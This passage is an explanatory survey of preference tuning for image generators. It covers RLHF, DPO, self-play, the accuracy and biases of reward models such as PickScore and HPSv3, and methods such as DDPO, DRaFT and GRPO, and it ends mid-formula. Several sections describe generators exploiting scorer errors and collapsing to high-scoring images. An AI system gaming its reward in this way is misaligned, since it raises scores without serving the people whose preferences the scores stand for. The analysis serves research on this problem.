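# Training image and other generative models against learned reward models: self-play, RLHF and direct preference optimisation

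## How image generators are trained on human preferences

A text-to-image model produces a picture to match a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of captioned images. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the open model researchers used in many of the early comparisons, was trained on LAION-5B, which contains about 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Developers then adjust the model to bring its pictures closer to what people like. This later stage is called preference tuning, and *SPROUT* (2026) describes it as a standard approach.

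Developers train image generators on human preferences in three broad ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate network, the reward model, to predict human judgements, then optimise the generator to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator on preference pairs, which are two images for the same prompt with one labelled as preferred. In self-play, the generator's own output or an older copy of the generator supplies the opponent, the training data or the judgement of which image is better.

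Papers use the terms RLHF and DPO inconsistently. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that its self-play method outperforms "RLHF-based methods", but the only such method in its experiments is a form of DPO. In the narrower sense, RLHF requires an explicit reward model, which DPO lacks, so outperforming DPO is not evidence of outperforming RLHF in that sense.

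### From noise to image

Most of the generators in question are diffusion models. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that such models can produce high-quality images. Training begins by spoiling good ones. The training program takes an image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ at random and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

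The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1, where the image is untouched, towards 0, where the image is almost entirely noise. A neural network takes the noisy image, the step number and the prompt, and predicts the noise that was added. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise.

To generate a picture, the sampler works in reverse, starting from pure noise. It uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this on the slightly cleaner result until a picture remains. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20 for SDXL, its larger successor. A different random seed gives different starting noise and so, normally, a different picture for the same prompt.

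Flow-matching models also start from noise, but their network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy image should move to become a finished one. Rectified flow, a type of flow matching, aims for nearly straight paths from noise to image, which a sampler can follow in fewer steps.

The many steps make preference tuning harder. A person judges only the finished picture, so training has to apply that one judgement to all 50 steps that produced it. Many paths can also lead to the same picture. Yuan and colleagues point out that calculating the exact probability a diffusion model gives to an image would require an integral over all of these paths, which is infeasible in practice. Training methods therefore use the probabilities of the individual steps, or approximations based on the noise-prediction error.

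### Why good examples are not enough

One way developers improve a generator is to collect good pictures and continue the original training on them. This is called supervised fine-tuning. In the usual pipeline, as *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) describes it, this step comes after pre-training and before preference tuning.

Part of the problem is the loss function. In their survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that likelihood and reconstruction losses often fail to match perceptual quality, meaning or physical plausibility. A sixth finger covers only a small patch of the picture, so it may add little to a squared error, though a viewer would reject the picture. A set of good pictures also contains no examples of bad ones, so supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the pictures in the set, but no term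 in its loss specifically penalises the generator's own mistakes.

Yuan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of image pairs labelled with human preferences. Scores stopped improving after about 50,000 examples. On the test prompts, the fine-tuned model scored 21.45 on PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices, compared with 21.20 for the original model and 21.89 for their DPO run, which also used the losing images. This supports training on comparisons, but supervised fine-tuning beat the same DPO run on ImageReward, another reward model, by 1.105 to 1.050. Both sets of scores come from reward models rather than from people judging the images.

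### From comparisons to a target

Preference data mostly consist of choices between two images, and a generator needs something it can maximise. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, makes the conversion. It assumes that every image $x$ has a hidden score $r(x)$ for a given prompt, and that the chance of one image beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A)-r(B)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

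Suppose image A has a score of 2 and image B a score of 1. The sigmoid of the difference, 1, is 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 will choose A. A difference of 3 gives 95 in 100, and equal scores give an even split. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these predictions, because only the differences between scores matter. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

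Fitting a single score to each image assumes that everyone judges images on the same scale. If half the viewers prefer photographs and the other half prefer paintings, the fitted score falls between the two and matches neither group's preferences. A single score also cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Given a score, one could simply train the generator to make it as high as possible. The generator would then move towards whatever the score favours, including images on which the score is wrong. The usual precaution is a charge for moving. Developers keep a frozen copy of the generator from before the tuning, the reference model, and maximise

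$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,c)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $p$ is the generator (called the policy in reinforcement learning) and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The first term is the average score of the generator's images. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ over the generator's images. It is zero when the two models give every image the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

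This objective has an exact solution, which *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) gives for the text-to-image case:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(c)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective shows why the formula holds. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z(c) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. The first term does not depend on the generator, so the objective is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens exactly when $p$ equals $p^*$.

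To see what $\beta$ does, suppose the reference model can produce only two images for some prompt, A in 10% of attempts and B in 90%, and A scores two points higher. With $\beta = 2$, the best generator produces A 23% of the time. This rises to 45% with $\beta = 1$ and 86% with $\beta = 0.5$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ B practically disappears. A low penalty for drifting from the reference model therefore gives a higher score but less variety. An image that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero whatever its score, so the ideal solution only reweights what the generator could already make.

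RLHF approaches this target by first fitting $r$ to human comparisons, then repeatedly sampling images, scoring them and adjusting the generator. DPO rearranges the formula to express $r$ as $\beta \log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that cancels when comparing two images for the same prompt. It then uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit the generator directly to the labelled pairs. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but they can produce different generators in practice, partly because they train on different images.

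### On-policy and off-policy data

Training data are on-policy when the current version of the generator produced them, and off-policy when an older version or a different model did. Pick-a-Pic is off-policy for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the start, because its images came from Dreamlike (a fine-tuned relative) and a test version of SDXL. The labels record which of those models' mistakes people disliked, so they may provide little information about the mistakes of the model being trained. He et al. add that the mismatch grows during training, since the generator changes with every update while the collected pairs stay the same.

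Fresh samples solve this problem but take more compute. According to *SPROUT*, the compute needed for an iteration rises in proportion to the number of prompts, and generating and scoring the images takes more than half of it. Many methods compromise by working in rounds. The generator produces a batch of images, which are ranked or scored, and then trains on that batch until the next round. The data are on-policy at the start of a round but become slightly stale as the generator changes. He et al. used this approach with 10,000 prompts in the first round and 20,000 in each later round, generating eight images per prompt.

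### Self-play, with and without rules

Self-play comes from games. Yuan and colleagues trace it to TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which improved by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go in the same way, without learning from human games. Liang and colleagues describe its predecessor, AlphaGo, as combining self-play with tree search and imitation of human play.

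Self-play works in games because the rules determine who has won. Applying them takes almost no computation and always gives the correct result, even when both players are far stronger than any person. A program can therefore play millions of games against itself and get accurate information from each one about which moves win.

Image generation has no built-in rule for deciding a winner. If two copies of a generator each draw an astronaut on a horse, the verdict on which drawing won has to come from elsewhere. Researchers have supplied that verdict in at least three ways and have called all of them self-play.

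One method trains the generator against an earlier copy of itself, which makes it the closest to self-play in games. Yuan and colleagues start with a set of good images and train each new version of the generator to tell them from the previous version's images. The image from the set always counts as the winner. The method is based on the same KL formula as before, but it replaces the human reward with a learned test of whether an image comes from the good set, and the reference model with the previous copy. They prove that the training loss is at its minimum once the generator's images have the same distribution as the set, so the game ends there. Nothing in the training rewards the generator for making images better than those in the set.

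A second procedure is to generate images, score them and keep the best. In *SPRO*, Jha, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) train a vision-language model to write prompts that lead to high scores, then fine-tune the image generator on the high-scoring results. Fixed scorers such as PickScore score the images, and there is no opponent. The method is described as free of human-labelled data, which is true of the new training, but the scorer was itself trained on human choices.

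In the remaining arrangement, the judge is the generator itself or a critic trained alongside it. *UniCorn* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that can both generate and interpret images. The model writes the prompts, generates eight images for each, and scores them from 0 to 10. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) calls this kind of division "role-based self-play", although the roles cooperate rather than compete. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) instead trains a critic to tell good reference images from generated ones, while training the generator to score well with that critic. Other work uses the same arrangement without calling it self-play. He and colleagues first train the generator on human-labelled pairs, then let it rank its own images, and call this self-rewarding. *Improving Text to Image Generation with Intrinsic Self Confidence Rewards* (2026) adds noise to the generator's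 finished images and rewards those from which the generator can recover that noise most accurately.

A generator trains on its own output in both self-play and on-policy RLHF, so this does not distinguish the two. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a recent model that generates a group of images for each prompt. Several reward models score the images, and the update favours the better ones in the group under a KL penalty. All the images in that loop are self-generated, but the method is not called self-play. It is more useful to compare where the judgement comes from and where training converges.

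| Procedure | Source of the judgement | Where training would come to rest |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A reward model fitted to human comparisons | The reference model, reweighted towards high reward |
| DPO on a fixed set | Human labels on pairs of images | The same formula, with the reward implied by the labels |
| Self-play against an earlier copy | Membership of a chosen set of images | The distribution of that set |
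| Generate, score and keep the best | Fixed scorers | The scorers' favourite images, unless something limits the drift |
| Generator as judge | The generator's own ratings or probabilities | No point fixed from outside, unless human data stay in the mix |
| Co-trained critic as judge | A critic that compares generated with reference images | Images that the critic cannot tell from the reference set |

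Like play against an earlier copy, the last row uses a set of outside images to define success, so it is closer to that method than to a generator that scores its own work. Labels can also mislead in the other direction. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhou, Gan and Wang, 2026) calls its method "self-play in data space". The image-generating and image-describing halves of one model set each other tasks, and the tasks that one half fails become the material for the next round. However, the scores come mainly from UnifiedReward, a frozen external reward model, and a penalty keeps the model close to its reference. Judged by where its scores come from, the method is RLHF on tasks that the model sets for itself.

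## Learned reward models for images and how well they track human choices

Researchers use a few image reward models, or scorers, as the training target in RLHF. Many papers on RLHF, DPO and self-play also use these scorers as evidence that the training worked. Both uses assume that people would prefer the image with the higher score. How often that is true depends on whose choices the developers collected, which images those people chose between, and what information the scorer receives.

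### Scorers built on CLIP and BLIP

The LAION aesthetic predictor is the simplest of the common scorers. Its developers built it to find attractive pictures in LAION-5B (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*). It relies on CLIP, a network that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which lie close together when a picture and a text match. The predictor multiplies each number in the image embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The developers fitted the weights to people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked an image. For the second version, they used about 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photography site. More complex networks fitted the ratings slightly better, but the developers kept the linear model because they preferred its rankings.

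The predictor never receives the prompt, so an attractive picture of a cat gets the same score whether the user asked for a cat or a bridge. Researchers also later used it to evaluate Stable Diffusion 1, which was itself trained on LAION images with a predicted score of 5 or higher.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, added the prompt as an input and replaced ratings with comparisons. They took users' prompts, with four to nine images for each, from the public collection DiffusionDB. Trained annotators rated the images for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. The rankings for 8,878 prompts yielded 136,892 pairs. ImageReward uses BLIP, a network that combines text and image features, followed by a small network that produces the score. Xu and colleagues trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss and froze part of BLIP because the model overfitted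 quickly.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who were making pictures for themselves. In its web application, a user types a prompt, receives two images and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users to produce a scorer called PickScore. It scores an image by the inner product of the prompt and image embeddings, which in the original CLIP measures only how well the two match.

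HPSv2 has almost the same design but different training data. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors and collected 798,090 choices. The images came from nine generators and a collection of captioned photographs, though only four of the generators contributed to the training set. About 28.5% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, the source ImageReward also used, included "artstation", the name of an art website, and 15.0% named the artist Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues were concerned about this, so they had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences with fewer style words.

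### Vision-language models as scorers

Since 2025, developers have also built scorers on vision-language models, language models that accept images as input. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen2-VL-7B and a new dataset, HPDv3, with 1.17 million comparisons. The dataset covers newer generators such as FLUX and includes high-quality photographs as an upper reference point. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except those taken from Midjourney users' own selections. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score, which makes its loss less sensitive to doubtful labels.

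Most of the improvement comes from the larger model. Under the same training conditions, a CLIP scorer reached 63.5% accuracy on the HPDv3 test set, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version reached 76.9%. With a standard ranking loss instead of the new loss, the 7-billion-parameter version still reached 76.3%.

EngageNet predicts how many likes an image will get on social media, rather than which image its creator will prefer. Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, collected tweets from 10,135 company accounts and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B, another vision-language model, to predict an image's likes relative to the account's other posts. The model also receives the company's name, the date, and a description of the image and its colours. Its predictions correlated with actual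 likes at 0.62, or 0.45 without the company and date. The correlations for PickScore, HPS, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor were between 0.03 and 0.07, so a scorer that predicts creators' choices fairly well can be almost useless for predicting an audience's response.

A developer can also ask a general vision-language model to judge images without fine-tuning it. Khurana and colleagues gave GPT-4V three worked examples, and its judgments had a correlation of only 0.15 with likes. GPT-4V is an old model and likes are unusually hard to predict, so this result is weak evidence of how well current models judge image quality.

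### Agreement with human choices

Yuan and colleagues tested four scorers on image pairs from 500 prompts in Pick-a-Pic. PickScore gave the higher score to the image the user had chosen in 74.07% of pairs, ImageReward in 62.00%, HPS in 61.54% and the aesthetic predictor in 51.89%. With roughly 500 pairs, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so the aesthetic predictor's result is indistinguishable from chance. The prompts came from Pick-a-Pic's training set, so PickScore had probably trained on many of the same pairs.

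Ma and colleagues provide newer figures on four separate test sets. Each entry is the percentage of human choices that the scorer predicted correctly.

| Scorer | HPDv3 test | HPDv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
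| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

HPSv3 scores highest in every column, but its training set had 1.5 million pairs, more than HPDv3 contains. Some of those pairs must have come from other sources, so the data in the other three test sets may not be entirely new to the model.

The percentages also mean different things in different columns. For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues allowed ties and gave half a point when only the user or only the scorer declared one. Random guessing scores 56.8% under that system, the same as the aesthetic predictor. The first four figures in the Pick-a-Pic column match those Kirstain and colleagues reported, but the two newer ones are comparable only if Ma and colleagues counted ties the same way.

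On HPDv2, the aesthetic predictor reaches 76.8% without using the prompts, ahead of ImageReward, probably because many pairs contain one plainly worse image. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. Comparing two fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is more like the second case, so for comparisons between training methods, an accuracy in the 60s is probably more realistic than one in the 80s.

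Disagreement between people also limits how accurate any scorer can be. In Xu and colleagues' data, two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time. If a share $p$ of people prefers one image, two people chosen at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Setting this to 0.653 gives $p \approx 0.78$. Even a scorer that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore match a single annotator at most about 78% of the time.

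Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore "superhuman" because it predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for their human judges. Those judges were friends and colleagues who saw only the prompt and the two images, while the person who wrote the prompt also knew what they had in mind. PickScore can therefore predict a stranger's choice slightly better than another stranger can, which is useful but a narrower claim than "superhuman" suggests.

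### Why PickScore does best on Pick-a-Pic

PickScore's training data came from the same application, kinds of prompt and generators as the Pick-a-Pic test, although the test prompts are separate from the training prompts. Kirstain and colleagues list other possible reasons for its lead over ImageReward and the first HPS, including a dataset more than five times larger and differences in model size, but did not separate these effects.

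PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of the same CLIP model, both fine-tuned for 4,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs, so they differ mainly in their training data. Each does better on the dataset it was trained on. PickScore leads by 6.7 points on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2 leads by 3.5 points on HPDv2. HPSv2's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues chose its training settings by their accuracy on the HPDv2 test set.

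Pick-a-Pic also represents some users and prompts much more than others. Wu and colleagues report that the 4.7% of distinct prompts that appear more than 50 times account for 34.9% of its examples. Kirstain and colleagues gave such examples less weight in training, but PickScore still gives an image and prompt the same score for every user. The dataset's user identifiers make it possible to study how tastes differ, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the dataset to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons.

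### Biases in the scores

Some of the errors are systematic. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the LAION aesthetic predictor, found signs that the predictor rates photographs higher than other images. A generator trained to raise this score could therefore move towards photographic styles even when the prompt asks for something else. At a cut-off of 6.5, the predictor was also more likely to keep images whose captions mentioned women and to filter out those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

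Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, tested four scorers by making the skin in a picture lighter or darker and leaving the rest unchanged. On 210 photographs of real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore gave lower scores to edits in both directions. They gave a similar penalty when the brightness of other parts of the picture was changed, which suggests that they were responding to signs of editing more than to skin colour. HPSv2 and ImageReward showed no clear penalty of this kind.

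The same audit shows that testing on generated faces can mislead. On faces generated by SDXL, the LAION predictor strongly favoured darker skin, but on real faces the effect reversed and was less than a sixth as large. This result does not rule out demographic bias. Xu also describes a separate audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, in which optimising images for ImageReward and HPS turned more than 80% of Black subjects into people whom the audit classified as White. That audit compared whole identities, including hair and facial features, while Xu changed only the lightness of the skin.

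Vision-language judges may have social biases. *AesBiasBench* (2025) tested such models for bias by gender, age and education, using 31,220 images rated by 438 people. In one of its examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked fear to different groups in a stereotyped way.

PickScore's best-documented visual bias is towards strong colour. Ma and colleagues used several scorers to select images over repeated rounds of generation, and the rounds guided by PickScore produced oversaturated pictures that sometimes departed from the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues had already found that PickScore sometimes scored a more attractive image above a more faithful one. They also suggest that people typically prefer more vivid images. PickScore may have learned this real preference without learning the point at which people find colour excessive. Xu's edits, which covered brightness and body width, do not test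 for similar biases towards fine detail or particular compositions.

### What a higher score is worth as evidence

A scorer that is wrong on a third of individual pairs can still rank generators well, because random errors cancel out over many prompts. Across 11 generators, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation with human judgements of 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.76 for the aesthetic predictor. But those generators, which ranged from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to FLUX, differed far more from each other than versions of one model fine-tuned in two ways. Testing on more prompts also does not remove systematic errors, such as overvaluing saturated colour.

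A gain on the scorer used in training is therefore the weakest evidence of improvement, since training can raise the score by exploiting the scorer's errors as well as by improving the pictures. The same problem arises, less directly, when the scorer and the generator learned from the same human choices. DPO on Pick-a-Pic never uses PickScore, but both are fitted to the same users' preferences, including any excessive liking for vivid colour. Yuan and colleagues' self-play method trains on the winning images from that dataset, so its PickScore results are weaker evidence for the same reason.

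In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, DPO beat the original model by 0.69 points of PickScore. If these points are on the scale PickScore uses for its predictions, a gap of that size between two images means that people should choose the higher-scoring one about two times in three. Yuan and colleagues also generated five images per prompt and kept the one with the highest average across the same four scorers they then reported. This raises every method's scores, and raises them more for a generator whose images vary more in quality.

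A held-out reward, a scorer not used in training, is better evidence than the training reward because its errors are less likely to match those of the training signal. It is not always fully independent, since PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP and may share its weaknesses. ImageReward builds on BLIP, so it is a better check on a generator trained with PickScore, even though it is less accurate on Pick-a-Pic.

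Human evaluation is stronger than any of these because it measures preference directly. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and asked people to compare the images that different scorers selected. People preferred PickScore's selection to CLIP's 71.3% of the time and to the aesthetic predictor's 85.1% of the time. With 100 prompts, a result near 71% has a margin of error of about nine points, so a human study of that size can establish a large difference between two methods but could easily miss a small one.

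## RLHF for image generators: optimising against an explicit reward model

Once developers have a reward model, they must turn its score for a finished image into changes to the generator's weights. Most methods sample images and make the denoising steps that led to high scores more likely. If the reward model is a neural network, developers can also calculate directly how each weight affects the score.

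### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each denoising step as a decision, so that standard reinforcement learning could apply. They called the method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). Its parts are:

- **State:** the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $(c, t, x_t)$.
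- **Action:** the next, less noisy image, $x_{t-1}$.
- **Policy:** the generator's probability of taking that action, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights.
- **Reward:** $r(x_0, c)$ when the picture is finished, and zero at every earlier step.

This avoids having to calculate the probability of a finished image, which is infeasible. A standard sampler draws each step from a normal distribution with a mean $\mu_\theta$ that the network predicts and a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$. The log-probability of one step is therefore $-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$ plus a constant.

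The gradient of the average reward is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

The formula follows from the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that a program can estimate from samples. The gradient of a whole path's log-probability is the sum of the gradients for its steps, because the starting noise does not depend on the weights.

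At each step, random noise moves the image slightly away from the network's prediction. The update shifts the prediction towards where the noise moved the image, in proportion to the final reward. The noise at any one step has very little effect on the final reward, so the estimate of the update is noisy and needs many images. The update uses only the reward's value, not its gradient, so any procedure that returns a number can serve as the reward.

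Black and colleagues trained generators to produce images with small or large JPEG files, and to score well on the LAION aesthetic predictor. They also trained for prompt matching. A vision-language model called LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how similar the description was to the prompt. Only the aesthetic predictor was fitted to human ratings of images, so only that experiment is RLHF in the narrow sense.

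In experiments, DDPO did significantly better than reward-weighted regression, even when the latter was run for several rounds. Reward-weighted regression continues ordinary denoising training on the generator's own images and gives high-scoring ones more weight. That weighting has a theoretical justification when the loss is an exact log-likelihood, but the denoising loss only approximates one.

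The gradient formula holds only for images generated with the current weights, so in principle each batch allows one update. To get several updates from a batch, DDPO multiplies each denoising step's term in the gradient by the ratio of that step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. This correction becomes inaccurate as the two sets of weights move apart, so DDPO limits, or clips, the ratio, a technique taken from proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

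Fan and colleagues developed DPOK, a similar method with an added KL penalty, at about the same time. According to Black and colleagues, DPOK used a single reward based on human preferences and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, whereas DDPO trained on up to 398 prompts at once.

A penalty on the distribution of finished images would again require their probabilities. The practical alternative is to compare the generator with the reference model at each step. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is

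$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

Summing the KL divergence at each step and averaging over the generator's own paths gives the KL divergence between the generator's and the reference model's distributions over whole paths. The divergence between their distributions of finished images is never larger, so keeping the per-step penalty small also keeps the generator's finished images close to the reference distribution. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Less, Achieve More* that DPOK's penalty is meant to prevent the generator from fooling the reward model.

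### Sending the reward's gradient back through the sampler

A policy gradient uses only one number from each image, its score. But PickScore and HPSv2 are neural networks, so a program can also calculate which small changes to the pixels would raise the score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used this information in a method called DRaFT. DRaFT generates an image, scores it, and applies the chain rule backwards from the score, through all 50 sampling steps, to the generator's weights.

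The main obstacle is memory. Calculating a gradient through a neural network requires the intermediate values, or activations, from its forward pass, so 50 sampling steps would require storing 50 sets of activations. Clark and colleagues reduced memory use with gradient checkpointing, which stores only the noisy input to each step and recalculates the activations as needed. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

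A simpler solution, DRaFT-K, still runs all 50 sampling steps but passes the gradient through only the last $K$. The program treats the noisy image entering those steps as a fixed input, so it can discard the activations from earlier steps. With $K=1$, it stores one set of activations and makes one backward pass through the denoising network instead of 50.

Clark and colleagues found that, for the same number of training steps, models performed better when gradients were sent through only the last $K$ sampling steps than through the full chain, where gradients could grow uncontrollably. Setting $K=1$ gave the best reward for the compute used. The gradient then comes only from the last sampling step, but the update also changes the earlier steps because the same network runs at every step.

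ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced alongside ImageReward, and AlignProp, by Prabhudesai and colleagues, also backpropagate the reward into the generator. ReFL stops the sampler at a random step near the end, has the network predict the finished image in one step, and scores that prediction. If it always stops at the last step, it is identical to DRaFT with $K=1$. Clark and colleagues' most efficient variant, DRaFT-LV, adds a little noise to several copies of the finished image, denoises each copy in one step, and combines the gradients. With two copies, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT with $K=1$, using about 10% more compute.

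These methods need a reward with a usable gradient. A count of the objects found by a detector does not have one, because it jumps from one whole number to the next. Access to the gradient also makes the scorer's mistakes easier to exploit. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to produce adversarial examples, and the models they trained for aesthetic scores eventually collapsed to very similar high-scoring images.

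### Scoring images in groups

Policy gradients became prominent again in 2025 through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm first used on language models. In May of that year, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to image generators. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), work on Flow-GRPO has since grown rapidly and spread to video, speech and 3D generation.

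GRPO deals with a weakness of using raw scores. PickScore gives typical images values in the low twenties, so the formula above would make every sampled path more likely, including those behind poor images. Over enough samples the better paths would still gain the most, but the estimate would be very noisy. It helps to subtract a baseline, the score one would expect for that prompt. PPO usually trains a second network to predict it. GRPO instead generates a group of $G$ images for the same prompt and uses their average. Each image then receives an advantage:

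$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes. Liu and colleagues' reward for counting is 1 minus the ratio of the counting error to the correct count. If the generator draws four images, containing four, four, three and one giraffes, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.306.

| Giraffes in the image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
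|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.63 |

Training makes the steps that produced the two correct images more likely and those that produced the image with one giraffe less likely. The image with three giraffes has no effect here, but it would have a positive advantage if the others in its group were worse.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. Rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.77 produce the same advantages as those in the table, although the differences are 25 times smaller. If such small differences are only noise in a learned scorer, the update still gives them as much weight as a missing giraffe. If all four rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the group provides no information.

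The advantage takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient. With $\rho_{i,t}$ as the ratio of the new to the old probability of step $t$ for image $i$, Flow-GRPO maximises the average over images and steps of

$$\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t$$

Clipping removes the incentive to move a step's probability further once it has changed by a fraction $\epsilon$ in the desired direction. If every update uses fresh images from the current model, the ratio is always 1. As *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out, GRPO then reduces to a policy gradient with a KL penalty, so it is closely related to DDPO and DPOK. *OP-GRPO* (2026) instead reuses older images and uses the ratio to correct for the difference between the current model and the one that generated them.

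*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that every step in generating an image gets the same advantage, even though some steps must matter more than others. Yan and colleagues argue that early steps are too chaotic to connect to the final reward, and that training on the last steps encourages the generator to exploit the reward model. Their method, AdaScope, therefore trains only on the middle steps, starting when the predicted image's match to the prompt stabilises and stopping when the reward levels off.

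Xue and colleagues got a different result when they tested several choices of steps to train on, using an image-generating version of HunyuanVideo, a video model. The first 30% of steps contributed disproportionately to performance, but training on those alone was still worse than training on all of them. The two groups used different models and methods, so the best choice of steps may depend on the generator.

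### Making a deterministic sampler explore

GRPO needs random variation at each step, but flow-matching models normally add randomness only through the starting noise. Different starting noise gives different images, but once it is fixed, the predicted velocities determine the rest of the path. Each step then has only one possible outcome, so there are no alternative actions to compare and no useful step probability to put in GRPO's probability ratio.

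Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO both solve this by adding noise during sampling. In mathematical terms, they replace an ordinary differential equation with a stochastic one. In the rectified-flow models that Liu and colleagues trained, $t$ runs from 1, pure noise, to 0, the finished image. The ordinary sampler takes a step of size $h$ by subtracting $h$ times the predicted velocity $v$. The random version is

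$$x_{t-h} = x_t - \left[v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\right]h + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z, \qquad \hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

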